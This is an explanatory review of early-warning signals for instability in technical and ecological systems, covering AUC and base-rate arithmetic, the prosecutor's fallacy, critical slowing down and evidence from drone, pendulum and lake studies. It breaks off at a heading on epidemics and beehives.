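# Early-warning signals of instability and governance breakdown in complex technical systems

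## What a warning signal is and how to score one

A warning signal is an observable quantity or event that its proposers expect to change or occur early enough before a failure for someone to act. Ecologists look for such signals in the fluctuations of a lake or a fish stock, grid engineers in the frequency and voltage of a power network, and refinery managers in the backlog of overdue valve tests. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) traces how the statistical versions spread over twenty years from ecology and climate science to many other disciplines. People now also look for warning signals in AI services and the organisations that run them.

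A complex technical system needs both stability and governance. A stable system returns to normal working after a disturbance, through physics or software. Governance is the rules, checks, reporting and authority that people use to keep the system within the limits where it can still recover. Either can fail while the other holds. A car with good tyres and a current inspection certificate, driven at a legal speed, can still spin on black ice, which is a failure of stability. If another driver has skipped three annual inspections and taped over the brake warning light, governance has failed even though the brakes still work. A passenger would notice nothing wrong in how that car moves, but its owner no longer has a way to learn of a worn brake pad in time.

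Instability and governance erosion show up in different places. A system that is losing stability may show it in its own readings. The best-studied sign is critical slowing down, in which a system approaching a loss of stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Governance erosion is the gradual weakening of the rules, checks, reporting and authority that keep a system within safe limits. If it shows up at all, it does so in records of what people do, such as postponed tests, reports no longer filed, or a limit that engineers routinely exceed because no disaster has followed. Sociologists call this last habit the normalisation of deviance. Normal readings from a reactor are therefore no evidence that anyone is still inspecting it properly.

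### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers divide their measures into leading and lagging indicators. *Performance indicators*, a briefing note on human factors, describes leading indicators as signs of how adequate an organisation's risk controls are before a problem occurs, and lagging indicators as evidence of how those controls performed once one does. For example, the share of pressure-relief valves overdue for testing is a leading indicator, and last year's count of fires is a lagging one.

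The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is harder to draw than those examples suggest. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, responding to the inquiry into the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and to British official guidance, called it "rather more problematic" than its frequent use implies. One dispute is over near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but did not. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* classes them as unwanted outcomes because each one means that a barrier or control has already failed. Specifying which event an indicator is supposed to precede resolves much of the dispute. A small leak comes after the failure of a seal but may still come before an explosion, so a lagging count of minor harm can serve as a warning signal of something worse. Finding out whether it does requires measurement, whether the count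 is labelled leading or lagging.

### Sensitivity, false alarms, AUC and lead time

Scoring a signal requires a set of cases, some that ended in failure and some that did not, and a rule for when the signal counts as present. Sensitivity is the share of failures that the signal precedes. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without a failure in which the signal appears. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Lead time is the interval between the first reliable signal and the failure.

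Most signals are quantities, such as a variance or a percentage of overdue tests, and somebody has to choose the level that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold brings more true alarms and more false ones. Whether missed alarms or false alarms matter more depends on how the signal is used. The review *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* puts sensitivity first when health officials want to spot an emerging disease, and specificity first when they want to know that a disease is gone, because a false signal would then lead them to declare it gone too soon.

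A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under the curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher on the signal than a randomly chosen surviving one. Suppose two failed plants scored 9 and 4, and three surviving plants scored 7, 3 and 2. The failed plant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failed plant and a survivor, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and below that the survivors tend to score higher than the failures.

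The literature on slower recovery long lacked error rates of this kind. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, the ecologists Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated them for a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards collapse, and generated 500 artificial series from each model. They then tested how well rising variance separated the drifting series from the stable ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, sensitivity was 25% for the simulated population, 5.0% for the water fleas and 5.4% for the ice core. The last two figures are about what random guessing would achieve. At 90% sensitivity, the false alarm rates were 49%, 81% and 93%. The test conditions favoured the signal, because the artificial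 collapses obeyed the theory behind it.

A signal's score depends heavily on the data. A more demanding method, which directly compared how well the two models fitted each series, separated the ice-core series (121 data points) without error. On the water fleas, with 16 points, it still found only 34% of the collapses at a 5% false alarm rate.

AUC does not reflect how early a warning comes or how rare failures are, and an operator needs to know both. A reading that climbs ten minutes before an explosion can have the same AUC as one that climbs six months before.

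### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

If 1% of 1,000 plant-years of operation end in failure, there are 10 failures and 990 uneventful years. A signal with 80% sensitivity appears before 8 of the 10 failures. If its false alarm rate is 10%, it also appears in 99 of the uneventful years. The operators therefore receive 107 alarms, of which 8, or about 7.5%, precede a failure.

In general, for a base rate b (the share of cases that end in failure), a sensitivity s and a false alarm rate f, Bayes' theorem gives

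share of alarms that are right = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

It is easier to see what is happening in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by s/f, here by 8. Since the odds began at 1 to 99, they end at 8 to 99, which is a large change and still a long way from likely. With the same signal and other base rates, the result looks like this:

| Base rate of failure | Failures per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
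|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The bottom row resembles a typical research design, such as the 500 stable and 500 collapsing series that Boettiger and Hastings generated. A signal can look excellent in such a design and still have more than nine in ten of its alarms turn out false in service, even if its sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same. When failures are rare, cutting false alarms helps more than raising sensitivity. At a 1% base rate, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alarms only from 7.5% to 9.2%, whereas a false alarm rate of 1% would raise it to 45%.

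An alarm that is usually wrong can still pay for itself if the response is cheap. In an example with invented prices, a failure costs $10 million, and an inspection costs $20,000 and prevents an impending failure half the time. Inspecting after all 107 alarms costs $2.14 million and avoids four failures on average, worth $40 million. Inspecting in all 1,000 plant-years, without using a signal, would avoid five failures on average but cost $20 million. These inspection figures hold only if operators carry out the hundredth inspection as carefully as the first, after about ninety that found nothing. If the only possible response were a shutdown at $1 million, the 107 shutdowns would cost $107 million and save at most $80 million, so the operators would do better to ignore the alarm.

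Financial markets show the same trade-off in practice. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of market crashes, found that variability rose before every known crash, but that seven other strong rises were not followed by a crash. The study therefore recommends a cost-benefit analysis before such signals are used to set policy.

### Why failed cases alone mislead

Measuring the false alarm rate requires cases that did not fail, but much of the evidence for warning signals comes from cases that did. A researcher who studied only the ten failures in the example above would find the signal in eight of them and might report an 80% success rate, without seeing the 99 uneventful years that had the same signal. Accident inquiries run the same risk. If most refineries have some overdue maintenance, investigators will find it at the one that exploded, whether or not it contributed to the explosion.

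Judging a signal in hindsight can make it look more reliable than it is. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, a study of two bird species, notes that researchers working with simulations and laboratory populations judge a signal after the fact, while a conservation manager has to judge a population whose fate is unknown. Someone who knows the date of a collapse can also choose, without intending to mislead, the stretch of data and the averaging window in which the signal looks best. Dakos and colleagues found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of the case studies they reviewed, but that result may overstate the warnings' reliability if researchers picked their cases because an abrupt change had already occurred.

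*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) examines how far selection alone can mislead. The fallacy's name comes from courtrooms. In *People v. Collins*, a Californian case of 1968, a mathematics instructor's evidence put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted the man who matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision. The figure did not give the chance that a matching person was innocent, since several people among millions may match. The corresponding mistake with warning signals is to treat how often a signal precedes known collapses as if it were how often a collapse follows the signal.

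Boettiger, in *prosecutors fallacy* (2012), an entry in his online notebook, traces the paper to an off-hand remark he made to Hastings, his doctoral adviser: a search through historical records for sudden shifts might pick out shifts that happened by chance, and the picking might make them look like successes for the theory. To test this they simulated a population in which births and deaths occur at random. Above a critical size the population returns to a healthy level; below it, deaths outrun births until nobody is left. They held every parameter constant, so conditions never deteriorated and there was no approaching tipping point to detect. Out of 20,000 runs, 266 collapsed anyway, through bad luck. (At one point the paper gives the total as 1,000, but its statement that such collapses occur in about 1% of simulations fits the larger number.)

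For each collapsed run, Boettiger and Hastings took 500 observations from before the collapse and slid a window of half that length along them. In each window they computed the variance, which measures how widely the population fluctuated, and the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembled the one before. In theory, both rise as a system nears a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings measured each indicator's trend with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1 that is positive when the indicator tends to rise. In the collapsed runs τ tended to be positive, and in many it was significantly larger than in otherwise identical runs that had survived. A second population model showed a similar bias. An analyst who had only the collapsed runs would have reported early warnings of a deterioration that never happened.

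This happens because a healthy population tends to return to its normal size, so it can reach the critical size by chance only through a quick run of steps in the same direction. During that run, each value resembles the last, which raises the autocorrelation, and the values lie far from normal, which raises the variance. If the run fills enough of the final window, both indicators rise even though recovery has not slowed.

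One might reply that these populations did collapse, so the signal was right. Drake, another ecologist, went further and proposed using the pattern to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, answered him with a simulation of a system that has only one resting state and therefore nowhere to collapse to:

dX = −αX dt + σ dB.

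Here X is the distance from rest, α the strength of the pull back, and σ the strength of the random noise dB. Series selected because they happened to wander unusually far from rest showed the same rising variance and autocorrelation before the extreme point. The pattern occurs in any large excursion, and most systems on a smaller excursion are about to turn back. It would also give little time to act, because the wait for a chance excursion of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), while the duration of the excursion itself grows only as log(L/σ).

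Experiments that follow many copies of a system, including copies left undisturbed, avoid the fallacy entirely. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching tipping point also helped. The fitted model did not show a drift towards a tipping point in any of the 266 collapsed runs, though Boettiger and Hastings warn against concluding that the method is immune to the fallacy. Nobody can run such experiments for blackouts, reactor accidents and lost spacecraft, so the best substitute is a comparison group of similar systems that did not fail.

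### Three questions to ask of any signal

A rise in an indicator before a failure thus leaves much unresolved. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that researchers often treat as one. The following sections apply these questions to each family of signals.

**Can the system produce the signal?** Slower recovery from disturbances precedes only some kinds of failure, and only when conditions worsen gradually. A sudden outside shock, a chance fluctuation or a very rapid change in conditions can cause a system to fail without it. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that even gradual change can lead to collapse without the usual signals, using fairly simple ecological models. For governance, the equivalent question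 is whether a weakening rule leaves any trace before harm occurs.

Whether anyone can detect a warning signal in the available data depends on how often and for how long people have measured, how noisy the readings are, and how closely the measured quantity follows the one that matters. Governance records have a further weakness, because the people whose discipline is slipping are often the ones who keep them.

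**Does it predict the outcome?** Even a signal that is possible in theory and clear in the data may appear just as often in systems that survive. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the standard signals but never undergo an abrupt transition. Proverbio and colleagues, whose own test on honey-bee hives gave poor results at this stage, also require that the signal arrive in time and add information beyond ordinary observation. An elaborate statistic is unnecessary if a falling average gives the same warning.

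## Slower recovery before a loss of stability

A system that recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances may be close to losing its stability. For example, a marble at the bottom of a bowl of syrup slides back when someone nudges it up the side. If someone flattens the bowl a little each day, the marble still rests in the same place but takes longer to return after each nudge. Once the bowl is flat, the marble stays wherever the last nudge left it, and once the bottom bulges upwards, a slight touch sends it away for good. Timing the marble's return would reveal the change much earlier than watching where it rests.

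### The return rate

Let x be the state of a system and f(x) the speed at which it changes, so that dx/dt = f(x). At an equilibrium, x*, that speed is zero. A small push moves the state to x* + ε. Close to the equilibrium f is nearly a straight line, so

dε/dt = λε, and therefore ε(t) = ε(0)·e^(λt),

where λ is the slope of f at x*. While λ is negative, the disturbance shrinks and loses half its size every ln 2/|λ| units of time. When λ reaches zero the disturbance no longer shrinks, and when λ is positive it grows. A machine with many moving parts has several such numbers, the eigenvalues of its equations of motion. The one whose real part lies closest to zero matters most, because its disturbance lasts longest.

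The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argued that this slowing down occurs in a wide class of systems near a tipping point, from fish stocks to the climate, whatever the details of each. One of their illustrations is a model of a harvested population:

dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1).

Here X is the size of the population and c the maximum harvest rate. Solving the equation at four harvest rates gives these results:

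| Harvest rate c | Population at rest | Half-life of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 18 |

The population collapses at a harvest rate of about 2.604. As the rate rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the population shrinks by only a seventh, while the half-life of a disturbance grows fivefold. Most of the slowing happens close to the collapse, which limits how much warning it gives if the harvest is rising fast.

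The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. The disturbance can be small enough to do no harm. Scheffer and colleagues point out that this test is impractical for most natural systems, but that small disturbances, such as changes in the weather, constantly affect these systems anyway. When a system recovers slowly, the effect of each disturbance lasts longer, which leaves a statistical trace in the system's ordinary fluctuations.

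### Why autocorrelation and variance rise

Suppose someone measures the system at regular intervals, and let x(t) now be its distance from rest at step t. The simplest model of its fluctuations is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise.

The noise is an independent random push at each step, with mean zero and variance σ². The number φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step. It equals e^(λΔt), where Δt is the time between measurements, so φ rises to 1 as λ rises to zero.

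The lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) is the correlation between successive measurements. To find it, we multiply both sides by x(t) and average. The new push is independent of the current state, so the noise term averages to zero. The average of x(t+1)·x(t) is therefore φ times the average of x(t)², which makes AC1 equal to φ.

The variance V follows from the same equation. If the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, V is the same at both steps, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives

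V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

| φ (and AC1) | Half-life of a disturbance, in steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33σ² |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96σ² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26σ² |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50σ² |

As φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples and a disturbance takes more than six times as long to halve.

Other changes can produce the same readings. If φ stays at 0.5 but the variance of the noise quadruples, the variance of the system rises to 5.33σ², about the same as in a system with φ at 0.9. AC1 does not depend on the strength of the noise, so many analysts prefer it. But it does depend on the correlation ρ between successive pushes, and equals (φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ). With φ and ρ both at 0.5, AC1 is 0.8, although the system recovers as quickly as before. A gust of wind that lasts for several measurements can have this effect on a drone.

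Machines under automatic control often become unstable by oscillating. As instability approaches, the oscillations die away more slowly, and the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) tends towards the cosine of the angle that the oscillation covers between two consecutive measurements. This cosine is close to 1 only if there are many measurements per oscillation, so someone who samples too slowly can miss the rise in AC1.

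### Computing the signal

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a variable that the weakening recovery affects. On a drone this might be the speed of the rotors.
2. Remove the slow trend, for example by subtracting a moving average. In a record that climbs steadily, each value lies close to the one before, and AC1 is high even if recovery is normal.
3. Choose a window of fixed length and slide it along what remains, one measurement at a time.
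4. In each window, compute the variance and AC1. To get AC1, correlate the measurements with the same measurements shifted by one step.
5. Test whether the results rise over time with Kendall's τ. Take every pair of windows, count the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtract those in which it is lower, and divide by the number of pairs. AC1 values of 0.50, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.61 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

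The standard significance test for τ assumes independent values, but neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. Their values therefore drift up and down together and can produce a large τ by chance. A safer method is to simulate many series from a system that is not approaching instability, process them in the same way, and count how often their τ is at least as large as the observed one.

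A short window gives a noisy estimate of AC1, but a long one mixes old data with new and responds late. The standard error of AC1 in a window of n measurements is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). With φ at 0.5, this is about 0.05 for 300 measurements and 0.12 for 48.

*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) was an early use of lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) on real data. It found that AC1 rose before eight large shifts in the Earth's ancient climate. All eight records ended in a shift, so they can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

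### Drones with damaged propellers

Unlike the climate, a drone, a reactor or a self-driving car has a controller that measures its state and corrects it many times a second. These corrections can hide damage by keeping the machine on its path while its margin for error shrinks. They can also cause instability, as when someone adjusting a shower that takes ten seconds to respond overshoots, first to scalding and then to freezing. Turning the tap further each time makes the swings worse.

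Before testing a real machine, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring, held in position by a motor with a delayed response (*Early warning signals for loss of control*, preprint, December 2025). The system becomes unstable when the controller's gain, the strength of its corrections, exceeds 4.59. As they increased the gain in steps from 0.5 to 3, AC1 rose and the disk margin shrank. The disk margin is a standard measure of how much change a controlled system can tolerate, but engineers need an accurate model of the system to calculate it, whereas AC1 requires only measurements.

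The real machine was a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which flew autonomously in a laboratory. *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened as researchers damaged its propeller blades. At about 30% damage the drone consistently lost control: its rotor speeds oscillated violently and it shot upwards, an event known as a flyaway. In demanding manoeuvres it sometimes lost control at only 15%. At 10% it followed its course almost as well as an undamaged drone, so a person watching it would have had little reason to worry.

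The researchers recorded 247 flights of about a minute each, all completed without a crash. The drone had no damage in 50 flights, 10% damage in 105 and 15% damage in 92. They damaged one propeller at a time. The drone hovered, flew in circles or traced the corners of a box, and in some flights a large fan blew at it.

They computed AC1 from the rotor speeds, which the drone's own electronics recorded. They reduced each record to 500 measurements a second and subtracted a moving average of three measurements. They then computed AC1 on the residuals in a sliding window of 300 measurements, or 0.6 seconds. They chose this window length so that AC1 on the undamaged drone was near 0.5, which left room for it to rise. For each flight, they took the median AC1 of each of the four rotors.

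They compared the damage levels using the probability of superiority, also called the AUC. Here it compares the medians from damaged flights with those from undamaged flights, counting ties as half.

| Position of the damaged propeller | 10% damage | 15% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Rear | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Front | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Right | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Damage to the rear rotors had more effect, probably because the battery sits towards the back of the drone and makes them work harder. When a front propeller had 10% damage, the rise was not statistically significant.

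van Beers and colleagues also varied the processing. They tried moving averages of 3 to 25 measurements and AC1 windows of 50 to 1,500. The rise remained largely significant, especially at 15% damage, though it became weaker in longer windows. A second drone with different control software could still hover at 55% damage, and its AC1 rose with damage too. With the fan on, 15% damage still stood out, but the researchers found it hard to tell the effect of 10% damage from that of the wind.

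### What 0.59 means for a single flight

The overall rise in AC1 was statistically significant at both damage levels (p < 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if damage had no effect, and with hundreds of medians even a slight difference can make it very small. The typical rise was 0.006 at 10% damage, about a quarter of the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of the undamaged values. At 15% damage it was 0.027, slightly more than that range.

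A probability of 0.59 means that a randomly chosen median from a flight with 10% damage is higher than one from an undamaged flight 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

In practice the engineer has only one flight to judge and needs an alarm threshold. If both sets of medians follow bell curves of equal width, a 10% false alarm rate gives a sensitivity of about 17% for an AUC of 0.59 and about 39% for an AUC of 0.76. If one flight in a hundred has a blade with 10% damage, fewer than 2% of the alarms will be right. These figures are only a guide, because the real damaged flights varied more than the undamaged ones.

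The signal becomes more useful if the engineer can wait for data from more flights. Under the same assumptions, and if flights vary independently, the AUC rises from 0.59 to 0.9 when the engineer compares the average of 32 recent flights with the average of 32 flights from when the drone was new. This would help a maintenance department decide which drones to inspect, but it would not help a drone already in the air.

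Pooling the data from all four rotors may understate how useful AC1 is as a warning sign. AC1 rose mostly in the rotor with the damaged propeller, but the researchers included the other three because an operator would not usually know where the damage was. Comparing each rotor with its own history might work better.

Other features of the experiment could make the result look stronger than it is. The analysis treats the four medians from one flight as independent, although the rotors share a controller, course and wind. The mix of tasks also differed between damage levels, and AC1 varies with the task. All 247 flights ended safely, so they show that AC1 tends to be higher on a damaged drone, but not how often a high AC1 precedes a loss of control.

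### Choosing the windows

The 0.6-second window in the propeller experiments was a matter of judgement. In September 2026, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, proposed rules for making the choice. They recommend measuring the output of the controller or the response of the motors it drives, since an unstable controller is likely to reveal itself there. For the windows they give two inequalities:

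D ≤ Fs/(4Fm) and W ≥ 8D.

D is the number of measurements in the moving average, W the number in the AC1 window, and Fs the number of measurements per second. Fm is a frequency the engineer chooses to separate ordinary steering from the faster movements in which instability tends to start. At the limits of both rules, the moving average covers a quarter of a cycle at that frequency and the AC1 window covers two cycles. A longer AC1 window is better for lasting changes and a shorter one for brief excursions.

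The researchers tried the rules on a simulated pendulum, a pole balanced upright on a moving cart. The controller planned its corrections with a model that left out the cart motor's delay. With 100 measurements a second and Fm at 6.25, the rules gave D = 4 and W = 32. They then multiplied the force that topples the pole by a factor d and ran 100 simulations at each setting.

| Toppling factor d | Average error in the pole's angle (radians) | Median AC1 | Runs in which the pole fell |
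|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1.0 (normal) | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 0.544 | – | 98% |

When the toppling force doubled from its normal value, AC1 rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The average error rose from 0.0024 to 0.0028 radians, an increase of less than 0.03 degrees, and was still slightly smaller than at half the normal force. AC1 rose at every step, but there was no clear sign of trouble in the error until d reached 2.5.

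A rise of 0.05 is still hard to detect in a single window of 32 measurements, where the standard error of AC1 is about 0.12. Averaging over ten seconds of data would reduce the error to roughly 0.02, small enough to detect the rise if nothing else changed during that time. But the poles that fell at d = 3 fell after 4.4 seconds on average, so a monitor that needs ten seconds would be useful only if the system approached instability gradually.

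van Beers and colleagues also hoped that a drone would show its weakness while hovering, so that nobody would have to risk a difficult manoeuvre to find it. In simulations this worked. They reduced the thrust of one rotor by up to 90%, and the drone could still hover, but its AC1 rose with the loss. At 80% it lost control in every attempt to fly a figure of eight.

Real flights gave a less encouraging result. The researchers cut a quadrotor's propeller blades to reduce the thrust of one rotor by 14.6% and then by 21.5%, and made five hovering flights in each condition. AC1 was clearly higher than the healthy drone's at 21.5%, but looked no different at 14.6%. The difference at 14.6% appeared only when the drone flew figures of eight, which it still managed well. At 21.5%, three of the five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash and the other two included flyaways. The failure to detect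 the 14.6% loss in a hover fits the theory, because the return rate depends on the operating condition and can be healthy in a hover but poor in a tight turn.

### How much time a warning gives

The propeller experiments do not give a lead time, since the researchers set the damage by hand between flights. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, July 2026) covers 91 actual losses of control on four drones. In 83 of them, the pilots had made the drone spin at up to 2,000 degrees a second. Because the motors responded with a delay, the drone started to wobble, and the wobble grew until the drone crashed. The researchers dated the loss of control to when the drone tilted by more than 90 degrees. The other eight events were flyaways.

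In preliminary tests, a high AC1 alone raised too many false alarms. The final method therefore compares the latest AC1 values with two reference sets, one from normal flight and one from the moment of losing control. If no crash data exist, an assumed AC1 range of 0.9 to 1 can replace the second set, which worked almost as well on the drone where the researchers tried both versions. To forecast the time left before control is lost, the method runs several detectors that use different lengths of past data. The detector using the shortest period should respond first, and the delay before the next one responds gives a rough indication of how quickly the problem is growing.

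The forecasts came up to 0.9 seconds before the loss of control. On the smallest drone, which weighs 56 grams, the average warning was about 0.44 seconds. A human pilot could do little in that time, but the drone's controller runs 4,000 cycles a second, so it could make about 1,760 corrections. The researchers consider this enough to prevent the crash, though they have not yet built a system that does so. The forecasts of the time remaining were imprecise. On the same drone, their errors had a standard deviation of 0.52 seconds, longer than the average warning.

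Across the four drones, the method correctly detected 90 of the 91 events. In the remaining flight, it raised the alarm too early, before the dangerous spin had begun. It also raised false alarms in 5 of 31 normal flights (16%). On the smallest drone, the researchers compared it with four neural networks trained to predict the same crashes. These raised the alarm too early in 6 to 32 of 49 flights, depending on the network.

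The eight flyaways are the better test of whether the method works on new cases, because the researchers had tuned it on spinning drones. It caught all eight, on two drones it had not been tuned for, using normal flights of those drones as the baseline. The researchers say it worked without adjustment, but they changed the windows for one of the two drones to suit its different filters. One false alarm in this group came during strong oscillations in rotor speed, which often led to a flyaway on that drone, so an operator might well have wanted to know about them.

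### What the signal leaves unknown

AC1 means little without a healthy baseline for comparison. With the same cart, pole and controller, the simulated pendulum's median AC1 was 0.74 in one experiment and 0.71 in another where the cart started from a slightly different position. AC1 was 0.79 when the toppling force had doubled and no poles fell, and also when the cart was ten times lighter and 1% of poles fell. A baseline can also be unhealthy. Van Beers and colleagues warn that a machine that starts out close to instability may fail before its AC1 changes noticeably. Their supposedly undamaged drone had one motor that ran 5°C hotter than the others, which they took as a sign of a fault or damage.

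The signal also does not show how far away the failure is. Extending the trend in the return rate to zero can badly overestimate the distance. In the harvested population, the return rate is 0.78 at a harvest rate of 1 and 0.47 at a harvest rate of 2. A straight line through those points reaches zero at a harvest rate of about 3.5, but the population collapses at 2.6, so a manager who relied on the line would still expect a comfortable margin when the collapse came.

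A rise in AC1 also does not identify its cause. Cut propellers, a failing motor, a software update and a change in the wind could all produce the rise. Comparing the four rotors may help locate a damaged propeller, but the operator still has to inspect the machine to find out what to repair.

Sudden faults give no such signal, because recovery slows only when a system spends time close to the point of instability. Suppose a drone has a φ of 0.5 until a blade snaps and φ jumps to 1.1. Every window before the break gives an AC1 of about 0.5, because the drone was recovering quickly. After the break, each disturbance doubles about every seven measurements, or 15 milliseconds at 500 measurements a second, while a window of 300 measurements takes 0.6 seconds to refill. The drone is out of control long before the window contains mostly new data. Van Beers and colleagues therefore exclude collisions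 and sudden catastrophic faults from what their method can predict.

Gradual damage can also lead to failure without slowing recovery first. A crack may grow in a drone's propeller blade for months. If the blade keeps its shape and thrust until it snaps, the drone will recover from gusts normally until then, and only someone who inspects the blade will find the crack.

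## How slower-recovery signals perform on real records

The clearest success outside the laboratory comes from Peter Lake, a small lake in northern Michigan. Minnows used to dominate it. They ate the water fleas that graze on algae, and they kept their own predators scarce by eating newly hatched bass. In a second stable state, adult bass keep the minnows scarce, the fleas multiply and the water clears. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues slowly pushed the lake from the first state to the second, as they describe in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011).

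The lake held 39 adult largemouth bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 in July 2009. By late August 2009 there were also about 1,280 young bass. A year later the lake's minnows, water fleas and algae had reached levels similar to those in neighbouring Paul Lake, which the researchers had left alone and where bass already dominated. *Time scale of resilience loss* explains that the two were halves of one hourglass-shaped lake until an earthen dike divided them, which makes them an unusually good pair to compare.

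Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. The researchers used daily values to compute the variance, AC1 and the return rate over the previous 28 days. In early July 2009, the return rate in Peter Lake fell close to zero and AC1 came close to 1. This was before the researchers added the last 15 bass, and more than 13 months before the two lakes looked alike. The variance was also high for most of that summer, at times far above that of Paul Lake, which had the same weather.

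That lead time is measured to the end of the transition. Carpenter's team could not determine when the lake passed its tipping point, and they report that the warnings appeared while the transition was under way. They also say they designed the experiment to give the signals the best possible chance.

A later trial tested whether a warning could come early enough to be useful. From 1 June 2015, researchers added about 80 grams of phosphorus a day to the 2.7-hectare Peter Lake to cause an algal bloom. They stopped when the indicators crossed a limit set in advance, and the algae soon declined to a level similar to that of the unfertilised lake. A third lake, which they kept fertilising, developed a large bloom. According to the University of Virginia, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. The trial shows that an alarm can leave time for a simple response, but with only one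 alarm and one bloom, it can't show how often such alarms would be wrong.

### Routine records from other lakes

In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (2016), Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues used ordinary monitoring data from five lakes in Europe and the United States, each with a well-documented abrupt shift. They chose 14 variables based on what ecologists knew about each lake, which gave 16 records leading up to a shift. For each record they computed four indicators: AC1, the standard deviation, the skewness (how lopsided the fluctuations are) and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones.

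In 14 of the 16 records, at least one indicator moved in the expected direction, but chance alone would do about as well. If each of four indicators had an even chance of moving in the expected direction, independently of the others, at least one would do so in 15 of 16 records. Of all 64 trends, 36 (56%) went in the expected direction. AC1 and the standard deviation rose together in five records, compared with four expected by chance. When Gsell and colleagues compared each trend with those in artificial series that had no approaching shift, only three of the 64 stood out in more than half of the comparisons. They had no similar lakes that had stayed stable, so they could not measure a false alarm rate on real lakes.

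*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) uses plankton records from nine lakes on three continents. It includes 44 series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not.

They first checked which of the lakes' abrupt changes were the kind that slower recovery should precede. They looked for a jump both over time and in response to a small change in conditions, for two distinct clusters of plankton density, and for signs that the lake could stay in either state under the same conditions. They tested plant-like and animal plankton separately in each lake, for a total of 18 cases. Only four met the criteria, and several changes that earlier researchers had treated as tipping points did not.

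They then estimated how often each method classified a series correctly. Some methods used the usual sliding (or rolling) window, and others used an expanding window, which starts short and adds each new measurement as it arrives.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several species combined, expanding window | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| One species, expanding window | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Several species combined, rolling window | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |
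| One species, rolling window | near 0.5 | 0.29 |
| EWSNet, a neural network | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Even the best figure, 0.71, has a 95% credible interval of 0.47 to 0.87, which includes 0.5, the level expected by chance. These results also overstate the methods' performance, because O'Brien and colleagues tried many ways of removing trends and seasonal patterns from the data and kept whichever worked best on the lakes that shifted.

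EWSNet was trained on simulated examples to recognise an approaching tipping point. On monthly data, one version detected 92% of real tipping points but also gave an alarm in 80% of the series without one, so an alarm multiplied the odds of a tipping point by only 1.15. A second version, trained on rescaled data, detected 12% and had a false alarm rate of 23%, so its alarms were weak evidence against a tipping point.

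### An epidemic and ten beehives

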